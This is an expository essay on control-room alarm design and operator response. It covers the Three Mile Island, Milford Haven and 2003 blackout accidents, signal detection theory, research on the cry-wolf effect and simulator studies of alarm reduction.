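On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The valve was on top of the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. It had opened correctly to relieve high pressure but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, which left much of the reactor's fuel uncovered and badly damaged.

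The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported in 1979 that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. The firm that designed the plant had recognised during the design stage that too many alarms would be dangerous, but it never resolved the problem. Even on ordinary days, at least 52 alarms were lit, a shift supervisor told the Commission.

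But the operators' most damaging mistake had other causes. They thought the valve had closed because of a panel light, which showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Emergency pumps started automatically and would have replaced the lost water, but the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because the water level in the pressuriser was high and they had learned to avoid filling it completely.

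A high water level in the pressuriser normally means that the reactor has plenty of water. With the valve at the top of the pressuriser stuck open, the level could rise while the rest of the system was losing water. The President's Commission concluded that if the operators had left the emergency water on, the fuel would not have been damaged, even with the valve open.

The Commission did not say that the operators would have left it on if there had been fewer alarms. It judged that a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room could have made the accident much easier to manage. One gap it identified supports the significance account. The panel displayed the temperature and pressure of the cooling water, but nothing directly indicated that this combination meant the water was turning to steam. Hiding ninety alarms would not have provided that indication. It might have given the operators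 time to work it out for themselves, though the supervisors and engineers who later took charge also had difficulty.

The President's Commission also blamed training that prepared the operators for normal running but paid too little attention to serious accidents. The written procedure for a stuck valve did not state that water would keep escaping until someone closed a second valve behind it. Poor maintenance added to these problems. Inspectors found many control room instruments out of calibration, and operators testified that a tag marking some equipment as out of service had covered an emergency water valve's indicator light.

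A similar incident had taken place in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. As at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and operators interfered with the emergency cooling. Nothing serious followed, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and a second valve was shut after about 20 minutes. One of the manufacturer's engineers urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it had sent none when the same sequence began at Three Mile Island 13 months later.

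Other investigations had blamed the accident on operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the operators' actions turned an incident into an accident, but considered such an accident eventually inevitable given the state of training, procedures and control room design. The alarms contributed by making a confusing situation harder to understand, but the operators cut the water because of a misleading light, a misleading level reading and their training.

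### The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff kept one large unit running, a cracker that breaks heavy oil down into lighter fuels. About five hours later, liquid that had built up in the unit reached the pipework of the flare, the stack that burns off waste gas. A pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of flammable material escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

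Engineers often cite this accident for its alarm flood, usually given as 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. If two operators had shared them equally, each would still have received about 13 times the recommended maximum for an upset. At 49 seconds per alarm, handling them all would have taken nearly four hours of work.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the investigation report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several causes, because it made the operators' response less effective. It also found that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The company had not maintained the plant and its instruments adequately, and had modified equipment without assessing the possible consequences. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when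 they should have shut it down.

The valve explains more than the number of alarms does. Liquid was flowing into a vessel and could not get out, so the level had to rise. Operators could have discovered this by comparing inflow with outflow, but HSE found that the screens did not provide the necessary overviews of the process. The operators would have had to make the comparison themselves from separate readings during a long and difficult morning.

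The workload account fits the last eleven minutes well, since nobody could have dealt with 275 alarms in that time. But that count cannot explain why, hours earlier, staff chose to keep the unit going and trusted the valve's indicated position. By the time of the alarm flood, staff needed to decide whether to shut the unit down, and no single alarm would have settled that.

### The North American blackout, 2003

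The blackout of 14 August 2003 involved the opposite problem, because alarms stopped reaching the operators at its centre. They worked for FirstEnergy, which ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron in Ohio. Shortly after 14:14, the company's alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it.

The server running the alarm program failed at 14:41. A backup took over, but it inherited the stalled program and failed too, at 14:54. These failures triggered automatic messages to the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. The server's checks indicated that everything was running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving, and the alarm program was still frozen.

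FirstEnergy did not regularly test the alarm program itself. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Council, which set the industry's operating standards, concludes that the computer staff would therefore not have known about the failure for at least the first 40 minutes, however well they communicated afterwards.

Meanwhile, at 15:05, a high-voltage line touched a tree and shut down, though it was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. Its power moved to other lines, and two more hit trees at 15:32 and 15:41. Smaller lines then became overloaded and failed. At 16:05 a fourth major line shut down. Within minutes the failures spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

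The operators did receive warnings by telephone. At 14:32 a neighbouring company, AEP, called to say that a line it shared with FirstEnergy had briefly shut down. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from the site, and the FirstEnergy operator replied that there had been no alarms, so there seemed to be no problem. Power stations also called to report strange voltages. Some operators began to suspect a problem but thought it was on somebody else's system. At 15:42 one of them finally told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating.

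A quiet alarm list looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the alarm program has stopped. FirstEnergy's operators took the silence as evidence that the grid was healthy and used it to dismiss accurate reports from outside. This was reasonable as long as they believed the program was working. Engineers can guard against this error by having the program send a regular signal to a separate device, which sounds a warning if the signal stops. FirstEnergy's system had no such safeguard. The safeguard matters more in a control room with well-managed alarms, because operators who normally hear few alarms will take longer to notice that there are none.

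Much of the information the operators needed was still available. The rest of the computer system kept collecting accurate measurements, and an operator who suspected a fault could have searched the screens for lines that had shut down. A wall map of the grid might have made such a loss stand out, but the room had none. With both servers down, the screens also slowed, at times taking 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three.

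Operators at MISO, the regional coordinator that oversaw the grid across several states, had alarms but still missed the first line failure. Their system reported that certain circuit breakers, the large switches at the ends of a line, had opened. To find out which line was affected, an operator had to look up each breaker separately. MISO did not learn that the first line had failed until staff went through the records that evening. This is the kind of failure the significance account predicts, because MISO had the data but its display did not connect the breakers to the line.

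Alarms were again only one of several problems. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines, which caused all three of the early line losses. It did not routinely calculate what would happen if one more line failed. Its operators had never practised a major emergency on a simulator, and they rarely told each other about the calls they had received. One of them worked across the hall from the others, and each kept a separate handwritten log.

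A working alarm program would probably have alerted the operators to the first loss at 15:05, an hour before the failures began to spread. Later simulations suggested that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed would have prevented the wider blackout. It is much less certain that the operators would have done so, because deliberately blacking out part of a city is a hard decision and they had little training for it. Even after 15:45, when the shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system, the company did not declare an emergency.

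### How common are badly designed alarm systems?

A German study suggests that weak alarm systems are widespread and not limited to the plants described in accident reports. Researchers examined 15 control room workplaces in several industries, using a checklist based on standards, guidelines and research on human abilities. They observed the work, took physical measurements, read documents, and interviewed operators and supervisors.

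None of the 15 met all the recommendations. Common weaknesses included poor prioritisation, too little allowance for the limits of human performance, and alarms that came without guidance on what to do. Many sites also had no systematic way to train operators to handle alarms or to improve the alarm system over time. These last two are management failures that better software alone would not fix.

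The researchers concluded that such weaknesses increase the risk of incidents. That is plausible, but the checklist measured whether workplaces followed the recommendations, not how well their operators coped with faults. A workplace could fail one minor item and still have a good alarm system. Fifteen workplaces are also too few to show how common each problem is in German industry, let alone elsewhere.

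### The limits of accident evidence

Investigators have hindsight, and often better records than the operators had. At Three Mile Island, the manufacturer had installed a special data recorder for the plant's start-up and never removed it. Investigators could study the large amount of information it preserved at leisure, while the operators had a jammed printer and a panel full of lights. That makes it hard to judge how clearly the important readings would have stood out to the operators that morning.

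Accident reports also leave out the floods that operators handled well, because an upset that ends safely rarely gets a public investigation, however many alarms it produced. Most of the consoles in Reising and Montgomery's survey had recorded more than 100 alarms in ten minutes at least once, so floods that large are evidently much more common than disasters.

Alarm floods can precede most accidents without making accidents more likely. Suppose 900 of 1,000 upsets produce floods, and ten upsets end in accidents, nine of them with floods. Investigators would find a flood in 90 per cent of accidents and might well blame it. Yet the accident rate would be 1 per cent both with a flood (9 in 900) and without one (1 in 100). These numbers are invented, and floods probably do some harm, but investigators cannot tell how much from accident reports alone. They would also need to count the upsets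 that ended safely.

Even a complete count would not by itself show that alarm floods cause accidents. A company that neglects its alarm system may neglect other things too, as the owners of Three Mile Island did with their instruments and training. Its plants could have more floods and more accidents without the floods causing the accidents. Experimenters can avoid this problem in a simulator by giving comparable crews the same fault and changing only the alarms.

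## When do operators stop believing warnings?

After many false alarms, people tend to respond more slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry wolf effect. They can measure it by setting how often a simulated alarm is wrong and counting how often people still respond. But an operator may be reasonable to ignore an alarm, because even a good detector can give mostly false alarms.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

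Suppose a computer checks pumps and sounds an alarm when their vibration exceeds a set limit. If a pump is damaged, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If the pump is healthy, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

Errors occur because readings vary. Suppose vibration averages 4 millimetres per second in healthy pumps and 7.6 in damaged ones, and readings in each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves overlap slightly, so no alarm limit can separate the groups completely.

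Signal detection theory describes such a detector with two numbers, its sensitivity and its threshold. The sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, or 3.6 in this case. The threshold here is the alarm limit. Lowering the limit catches more damaged pumps but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error at once, engineers have to improve the sensitivity, for example by fitting a better sensor.

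### Why most alarms can be false

With a limit of 6.3, the alarm detects about 90 per cent of damaged pumps and sounds on only 1 per cent of checks on healthy ones. How often it is right also depends on the base rate, meaning how common damaged pumps are. True alarms come only from damaged pumps and false alarms only from healthy ones, so:

chance that an alarm is true = (fault rate × detection rate) ÷ [(fault rate × detection rate) + ((1 − fault rate) × false-alarm rate)]

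If one check in 1,000 finds a damaged pump, 100,000 checks will include 100 damaged pumps and 99,900 healthy ones. The alarm sounds for 90 of the damaged pumps and for 1 per cent of the healthy ones, or 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are true, or about 8 per cent. If one check in ten found a damaged pump, about 91 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be true.

Moving the limit changes the balance considerably.

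| Alarm limit (mm per second) | Damaged pumps detected, out of 100 | False alarms in 100,000 checks | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 6.3 | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 7.1 | 69 | about 100 | 41% |

Silence is much more trustworthy than an alarm. At the middle limit, the alarm stays silent on 98,911 checks and misses a fault on only ten of them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) note in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that when faults are rarer, alarms are less believable and silence is more believable.

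An alarm limit can be right even if most of its alarms are false. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, argue that some false alarms are worth accepting because misses can do so much harm. At the middle limit, there are about 11 false alarms for each true one. An operator who cannot check the pump should therefore respond to every alarm if missing a damaged pump is more than 11 times as bad as responding unnecessarily. If it is less than 11 times as bad, the operator should ignore them all.

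### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Joachim Meyer, who studied how people use warnings, distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm system. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds. Reliance means taking no action while it is silent, and usually attending to something else. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators relied in this way on an alarm program that had stalled.

*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) describes an experiment in which students looked for visual signals with the help of a warning indicator, in a task that resembled controlling a production line. The students partly adjusted to how informative the indicator was. But those with an uninformative one kept responding to it throughout the experiment, so people can believe a warning too much as well as too little.

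In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If a system gives many false alarms but never misses a fault, operators can still trust its silence completely.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 of these failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. A fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the failures. Students knew which kind of error to expect.

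False alarms reduced compliance, as expected. Students whose system was prone to false alarms took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with a perfect system and 0.37 seconds for those whose system missed failures. Students with no alarm responded to the same failures in 0.91 seconds, faster than those with the false-alarm-prone system.

False alarms also reduced reliance. Students whose system gave false alarms controlled the target less accurately than those with the perfect system, even before any alarm sounded. They seem to have kept looking at the gauge, although their alarm never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may come to distrust the whole system. The students may also have watched the gauge so that they could judge the next alarm faster, which would be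 sensible even if they knew that silence meant no failure.

Later results conflict. Manzey and colleagues found that people relied on silence when it was trustworthy, even if 90 per cent of the alarms were false. But they count Meyer's own later experiment, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, as evidence that relying on silence and complying with alarms affect each other. Designers therefore cannot assume that a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to dismiss it.

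### How often people respond to unreliable alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true, a pattern called probability matching. The rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

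Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms produces more errors than responding the same way to every alarm. If 75 of 100 alarms are true and nobody can tell which, responding to all of them gives 75 correct decisions. Responding to a random 75 gives about 62, because the operator ignores some true alarms and acts on some false ones.

Lowering a plant's alarm limits to make it safer can also fail because of matching. If operators in the pump example matched exactly, they would deal with about 28 of every 100 damaged pumps at a limit of 7.1, about 7 at 6.3, and only 1 at 5.3, even though the detector would catch 99 at that lowest limit.

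The average response rate can hide different strategies. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 56 students do arithmetic to order supplies for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm flagged containers of poor product. They varied the share of bad containers so that between 10 and 90 per cent of alarms were true. Average response rates followed alarm reliability fairly closely, much as matching would predict. But among the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

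Students gained or lost the same number of points for a right or wrong decision, so ignoring alarms that were usually false was a good strategy, and it left more time for the arithmetic. The cry wolf effect here was partly a sensible response to this scoring, which penalized misses and false alarms equally, although a miss would be more serious in a real plant.

### When people can check

The students in that experiment could not check whether an alarm was true. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students inspect the container before responding, which took about eight seconds and interrupted their other work. The cry wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked nearly all of them, and 98 per cent of their decisions about alarms were correct. When seven alarms in ten were true, only 82 per cent of decisions were correct, because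 students more often acted without checking.

The checking took time from their other task. Students whose alarms were right half the time or less averaged about 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. So false alarms can leave operators less time for other work even when they respond to them conscientiously.

Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds changed little. Only three of 60 students ignored more than 80 per cent of alarms. Adding another task did affect how people responded. This matters for control rooms, where operators can usually compare an alarm with other readings but may not have time during an upset. A check in the experiment also showed for certain whether an alarm was true, which one more reading from a plant often cannot do.

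### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

Professionals who can see the situation for themselves may not show the cry wolf effect at all. In air traffic control, a system warns controllers when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar records from around 495 of these alerts. Overall, 45 per cent were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58 per cent.

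Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that these controllers responded later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so the unanswered alerts may not reflect a cry wolf effect. The team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, also reports that centres with more false alerts had no more cases of aircraft actually coming too close.

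This is better evidence about skilled work than an experiment on students, and it fits the finding that people ignore fewer alarms when they can check them. Controllers watch the aircraft continuously, so they have often already seen what an alert warns them about. When a conflict was harder to picture, they depended more on the system to warn them but complied less with its alerts. A plant operator facing an unfamiliar fault may be closer to that situation.

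The records also compare centres that may have differed in traffic and training, and they provide little evidence about systems with much higher rates of false alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts from one such system in West Africa over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers coped when about half of alerts were false, but this may not hold when nearly all of them are.

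### True alarms that need no action

An alarm can be accurate and still need no response, as when an alert is based on an aircraft's old path after the controller has already told the aircraft to turn. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings at centres handling cruising aircraft were nuisance alerts. These estimates include accurate alerts that the controller did not need, so they are not false-alarm rates.

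In *Evaluation of a conventional process-alarm system in a fertilizer plant*, Kragt and Bonten (1983) recorded every alarm over 63 hours and asked eight experienced operators to rate them. According to Stanton et al., only 7 per cent led to action. Operators used the alarms mainly to follow what the plant was doing, so the other 93 per cent were not necessarily false. Kragt and Bonten thought "annunciator system" a better name for the alarm system.

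Some of those signals were chattering or redundant alarms, and others probably confirmed that a process had reached the stage the operator expected. *Alarm initiated activities* (Stanton, 1994) describes operators deciding whether to ignore an alarm, monitor the situation, try a quick correction or investigate the cause. Monitoring may not appear in a record of actions, but it can change what the operator does later.

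False alarms and unneeded true alarms need different remedies. A better sensor or a higher limit can reduce false alarms. But even a perfect sensor would report low flow after a planned shutdown, so engineers need state-based rules or a separate status display to handle unneeded true alarms. Either kind could teach operators that alarms rarely need action, but experiments that vary only how often an alarm is false do not measure how strongly unneeded true alarms have this effect.

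### Warnings that state how likely a fault is

Designers can set several limits instead of one, so that each level of warning shows how likely a fault is. A yellow warning might mean that a fault is possible and a red one that it is probable. Researchers call these likelihood alarms. The alarm priorities in most plants do not show this likelihood.

Studies of graded warnings have had mixed results. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, found that people made fewer wrong decisions with graded warnings than with an ordinary alarm because they made fewer unnecessary responses, not because they missed fewer faults. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from adding a level to cockpit traffic alerts, although the levels reflected the distance between aircraft more than the likelihood that an alert was true.

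*Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) compared four alarm designs in the same kind of simulated chemical plant, with 60 students who could not check the alarms. The first was an ordinary alarm with a low limit, and 43 per cent of its alarms were true. The second split its alarms into red ones, of which 88 per cent were true, and yellow ones, of which 29 per cent were true. The third added a level between red and yellow. The fourth was an ordinary alarm with a higher limit, and 69 per cent of its alarms were true.

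The simple alarm with the higher limit worked best. It missed more bad containers than the others, but students responded to its alarms so consistently that the student and alarm together missed fewer. The system with three warning levels also did better than the ordinary low-limit alarm at separating good containers from bad. However, most of its users ignored the lowest level and half treated the middle level like a full alarm, which in effect turned it into a simple alarm with a higher limit.

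Plants should be cautious about raising their limits on this evidence. In the experiment, 30 per cent of containers were bad, whereas serious faults are usually rare. In the pump example, a red warning that was right 88 per cent of the time would need a limit of about 7.9 and would catch only 38 of every 100 damaged pumps. Zirk and colleagues also doubt that many designers would accept a system that deliberately misses more faults, since the designers could be held responsible for the consequences. A stated likelihood can also become wrong if faults are more common during start-up than in normal running.

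### Many alarms from one fault

Most of these experiments present one alarm at a time, each independent of the last. But a spreading fault produces many related alarms, so an operator has to judge what they mean together.

Suppose a second detector, as good as the first but with independent errors, also sounds for one of the pumps. The chance that the pump is damaged rises from 8 per cent to about 89 per cent. If both alarms use the same sensor and therefore always make the same errors, the chance stays at 8 per cent. An operator therefore needs to know how the equipment is connected to judge how far to believe a pair of alarms, which is an example of the context sensitivity at the centre of the significance account.

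In the blocked strainer example, an operator could believe every alarm and still not know what to do, so judging whether alarms are true may not be the main difficulty during an alarm flood.

Operators may also fail to respond for reasons other than disbelief. Stanton describes a 1989 study in which Moray and Rotenberg recorded people's eye movements as they managed faults in a simulated process. People often looked at a second fault several times without acting on it. Moray and Rotenberg thought these people probably wanted to finish dealing with the first fault before starting on another. An experimenter who only counted unanswered alarms could easily mistake this for the cry wolf effect.

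## Does showing fewer alarms help?

Engineers can often remove more than half of the alarms in an upset, which should help if operators stop responding because most alarms need no action. Experiments confirm that people respond better when a very high alarm rate falls. But in the most thorough simulator study, removing about three-quarters of the alarms barely changed how well crews handled faults, although the operators strongly preferred having fewer.

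### How engineers reduce the number of alarms

The simplest methods deal with readings that waver around a limit. A deadband has to be wider than the wavering. If sloshing moves the level in a tank by 0.4 percentage points, a deadband of 0.5 points will stop the alarm from chattering. A much wider deadband would keep the alarm active long after the level had dropped.

A delay before an alarm activates screens out brief peaks, and a delay before it clears turns a string of short alarms into one long one. But the activation delay uses up time the operator may need. Ten seconds hardly matters when the operator has 15 minutes to deal with a tank, but it is half the available time when a machine can wreck itself in 20 seconds.

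Other methods rely on logic, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes several. Software can keep status messages off the alarm list. It can hide a "high" alarm once the same reading has set off the "very high" one. It can also show a cause and hide its consequences, for example by listing a stopped pump but not the resulting low flow. Rules based on the plant's state can hide other alarms, such as the one for low pressure during start-up.

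Some software adds an alarm when an expected event does not happen. For example, it can raise an alarm if a reactor's control rods fail to drop all the way in after a shutdown signal. Such an alarm could be more useful than dozens of ordinary ones, but it also makes the list longer. The Commission found that researchers had not properly tested whether the benefit outweighs this drawback.

Designers also have to decide what happens to the alarms they remove. Filtering discards them, so the operator cannot see them. Suppression, in the Commission's narrower use of the word, keeps them on a screen that the operator can call up. Designers can also move minor alarms to a silent second list that stays in view on a separate screen. Suppressed alarms help only if the operator thinks to look for them. A second list avoids that problem, but it can distract the operator because it is always in view.

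### The blocked strainer with fewer alarms

In the invented example of the blocked strainer, two cooling pumps failed and the operator received 28 alarms in about eight minutes. Applying these methods in turn would leave nine alarms.

| Method | Alarms hidden | Alarms left |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before an alarm clears | The second low-pressure and low-flow alarms for the cooling water | 26 |
| Status messages taken off the list | Standby pump started; cooling valve fully open; vent valve open; feed valve closed | 22 |
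| One alarm for each condition | Two of the three high-temperature alarms; one of the two for reactor pressure | 19 |
| Cause shown, consequences hidden | Low water pressure and low water flow, after the pump stops | 17 |
| State-based rules after a safety trip | Low feed flow; high feed pump pressure; all six alarms from the column | 9 |

At 49 seconds each, nine alarms would take about 7 minutes to work through instead of 23 minutes. The list would also be easier to understand. Its first four lines would show high vibration and a stop on one pump, then the same on the other, which suggests a shared cause. Engineers who remove the right data can therefore make the meaning of the rest clearer.

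The feed tank's high-level alarm stays on the screen because the state-based rules hide only the alarms listed in them. Those rules were easy to get right because the fault had already been worked out in detail. Engineers usually have to write such rules without knowing which fault will occur.

### How many alarms can people handle?

The recommended alarm rates rest largely on engineers' judgement. The Center for Operator Performance, an American group of operating companies and equipment makers, paid Louisiana State University to test them. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010), 39 volunteers ran a simulated pipeline at five alarm rates, from 1 to 20 alarms in ten minutes. They faced the five rates once with an alarm list ordered by time and once with a list grouped by priority.

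The student volunteers performed almost identically at every rate from one alarm to ten, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010). At 20 alarms they did much worse, but they did about 40 per cent better when the list was grouped by priority than when it was ordered by time. They kept up with the important alarms by spending less time on minor ones.

A journal article on the experiment, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015), recommends no more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, the highest rate at which the students showed no decline. The experiment didn't test any rate between 10 and 20 alarms in 10 minutes, so their real limit could have been 12 or 18.

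Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, repeated the test with 25 working pipeline and refinery operators, in hour-long sessions with 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. Their response times were significantly different at 25 and 30 alarms. David Strobhar of the Center and Craig Harvey of the university report in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* that the operators took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, a new one arrives every 20 seconds, so a queue began to form.

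Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the ISA and EEMUA targets are conservative, which is fair for the task they tested. But, as they acknowledge, the operators had no other work to do, so the experiment shows the most alarms an operator could handle. An operator who needs 26 seconds per alarm can handle at most about 23 in ten minutes, or about 12 at the 49 seconds per alarm that Reising and Montgomery reported.

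Experience made a difference only at the higher rates. When the professionals repeated part of the students' test, the two groups performed about equally well with ten alarms in ten minutes, but with 20 alarms the professionals were about twice as fast.

### Why priority grouping helped professionals less

Four-fifths of the professionals preferred the list grouped by priority. They were slightly faster with it on average, but Buddaraju found no statistically significant difference.

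The most likely reason is the mix of alarms. The students received equal numbers of high-, medium- and low-priority alarms, so at 20 alarms in ten minutes, about seven were high priority. The professionals received the recommended mix of 5 per cent high, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low. Even at 30 alarms in ten minutes, they saw only one or two high-priority alarms, fewer than the students saw at ten alarms in ten minutes.

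The list ordered by time also used colour to show priority. One or two alarms in a distinctive colour are easy to find among thirty, so grouping by priority saves little effort. Seven are harder to track when mixed with thirteen others. Grouping also doesn't separate the 24 low-priority alarms from one another.

The professionals' skill may also have mattered, since they were much faster than the students at high alarm rates. The two experiments differed in participants, length and mix of alarms, so we cannot tell which difference was responsible. *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response* (Datta, 2014) later found that a revised version of the priority display produced faster responses than either of the original lists, so the layout's details matter too.

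If the mix is the main reason, grouping by priority will help most at plants that give too many alarms a high priority. Those plants would do better to correct the priorities first.

### Slower alarms or fewer irrelevant ones?

When irrelevant alarms are removed, alarms usually arrive less often and a larger share of them matter. Stanton et al. designed an experiment to separate these two effects.

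Forty-five people, none of them control room staff, took part in nine groups of five. Messages from a real power station scrolled down a screen, and participants had to say whether the top message was one of four targets. A new message appeared every one, four or eight seconds, and 2, 6 or 10 per cent of messages were targets. When participants had spare time, they also judged whether pairs of rotated shapes matched.

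People detected targets less well when messages came every second than when they came every four or eight seconds. Slowing the messages from every four seconds to every eight did not improve detection. The share of targets had no significant effect on detection, and neither the message rate nor the share of targets affected how well people matched the shapes.

Stanton et al. infer that removing irrelevant alarms does not help people detect the important ones, and that designers should put more effort into choosing and presenting alarms well. The first inference goes too far, because removing alarms also makes the rest arrive more slowly. Suppose a plant cuts 100 alarms to 20 without losing the two that matter. The share of relevant alarms rises from 2 to 10 per cent, which made no difference in the experiment. But if the 100 alarms were arriving at one per second, the remaining 20 would arrive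 every five seconds on average, and a slowdown of about that size did help.

The result fits the workload account better than the clutter account. Fewer alarms gave people more time for each one, and the benefit stopped once they had enough time. But with only five people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of irrelevant messages. Participants also had to classify only the top message, so the others hardly interfered. Irrelevant alarms might do more harm when an operator has to search a long list for one that matters.

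Four seconds was enough to recognise a message in this task, but an operator also has to work out what caused an alarm and what to do about it. Simulator studies can test more of that work.

### Early simulator studies

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed earlier research and found no clear pattern in whether showing fewer alarms helps. In a 1982 test at Halden, a nuclear research centre in Norway, inexperienced students looking at still displays identified some faults more accurately from shortened alarm lists, but they were no faster. In 1985, another Halden team tested seven two-person crews on a running simulation and found that a filter that removed about half the alarms had little effect. Crews detected 81 per cent of events early in a scenario but only 51 per cent of later ones, and the filter did not solve this problem.

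A Japanese system gave better results by ranking alarms instead of discarding them. It coloured alarms red for action needed, yellow for caution and green for status. Yushi Fujita's team tested it with nine crews of three experienced operators. The system did not help the crews identify the first fault, but they found a second fault faster in three of four scenarios. This is useful because operators who are busy with one fault can easily miss another.

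Thomas Sanquist and Fujita reported less encouraging results in 1989. According to Stanton et al., they compared a conventional alarm system with an advanced one that coloured alarms by importance and reduced their number by 80 per cent. Operators with the advanced system took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control.

Sanquist and Fujita suggested that the extra actions might reflect better diagnosis and control. An operator who understands a fault may find more to do about it, but the slower recovery makes this explanation less convincing. Stanton et al. suggest that operators had used the removed alarms to keep track of the plant and had to look for that information elsewhere. The advanced system changed the colours as well as the number of alarms, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of showing fewer alarms. The tests may also have involved only three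 operators, the number in a 1988 paper by Sanquist and Fujita that could describe the same tests. That paper found no improvement.

The best early evidence for hiding alarms came from an American test with 15 licensed nuclear operators. One display hid the alarms that normally follow a reactor shutdown. Operators using it missed half as many unusual alarms as they did with a typical panel of tiles. But they used an alarm simulator and were not running a whole plant. One operator also objected that the timing of the normal alarms helps a crew understand what is happening.

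### Six nuclear crews at Halden

Many earlier studies had changed several features of an alarm system at once, so the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored an experiment to test each feature separately. Six two-person crews from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland worked in a full simulator at Halden, which reproduced a plant much like their own. The operators averaged about ten years of control room experience.

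Each crew handled 16 scenarios lasting 30 to 45 minutes, from a simple turbine shutdown to a leak hidden inside a steam generator. The researchers compared three levels of alarm reduction:

- The full set of alarms, with nothing removed.
- A moderate cut of about 50 per cent, which removed status messages, momentary alarms and alarms from equipment that was not in use.
- A large cut of about 75 per cent, which also removed redundant alarms.

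The researchers combined these levels with different displays and either suppressed the removed alarms or moved them to a second list. An expert scored each crew on the steps it should have taken, and a computer compared the state of the plant with the best achievable result. They also measured workload with NASA-TLX and paused each scenario three times to test situation awareness.

Every crew detected and dealt with every fault. None of the changes to the alarm system had a significant effect on the state of the plant. The expert's scores, in which higher is better, did not rise consistently with the size of the cut. They averaged 76 with the large cut and 68 with the moderate one, and crews with no reduction scored about the same as those with the large cut.

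The results for workload and situation awareness were just as hard to interpret. After the moderate cut, operators reported slightly less workload when the removed alarms were suppressed (37 out of 100) than when they were on a second list (39). After the large cut, they reported more workload with suppression (41) than with the second list (37). Operators had better situation awareness with suppression than with the second list early in a scenario, but worse later.

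Some of these differences are probably due to chance. The researchers made many comparisons and counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 10 per cent of the time. By that standard, about ten of every hundred comparisons would look significant even if the alarm system made no difference.

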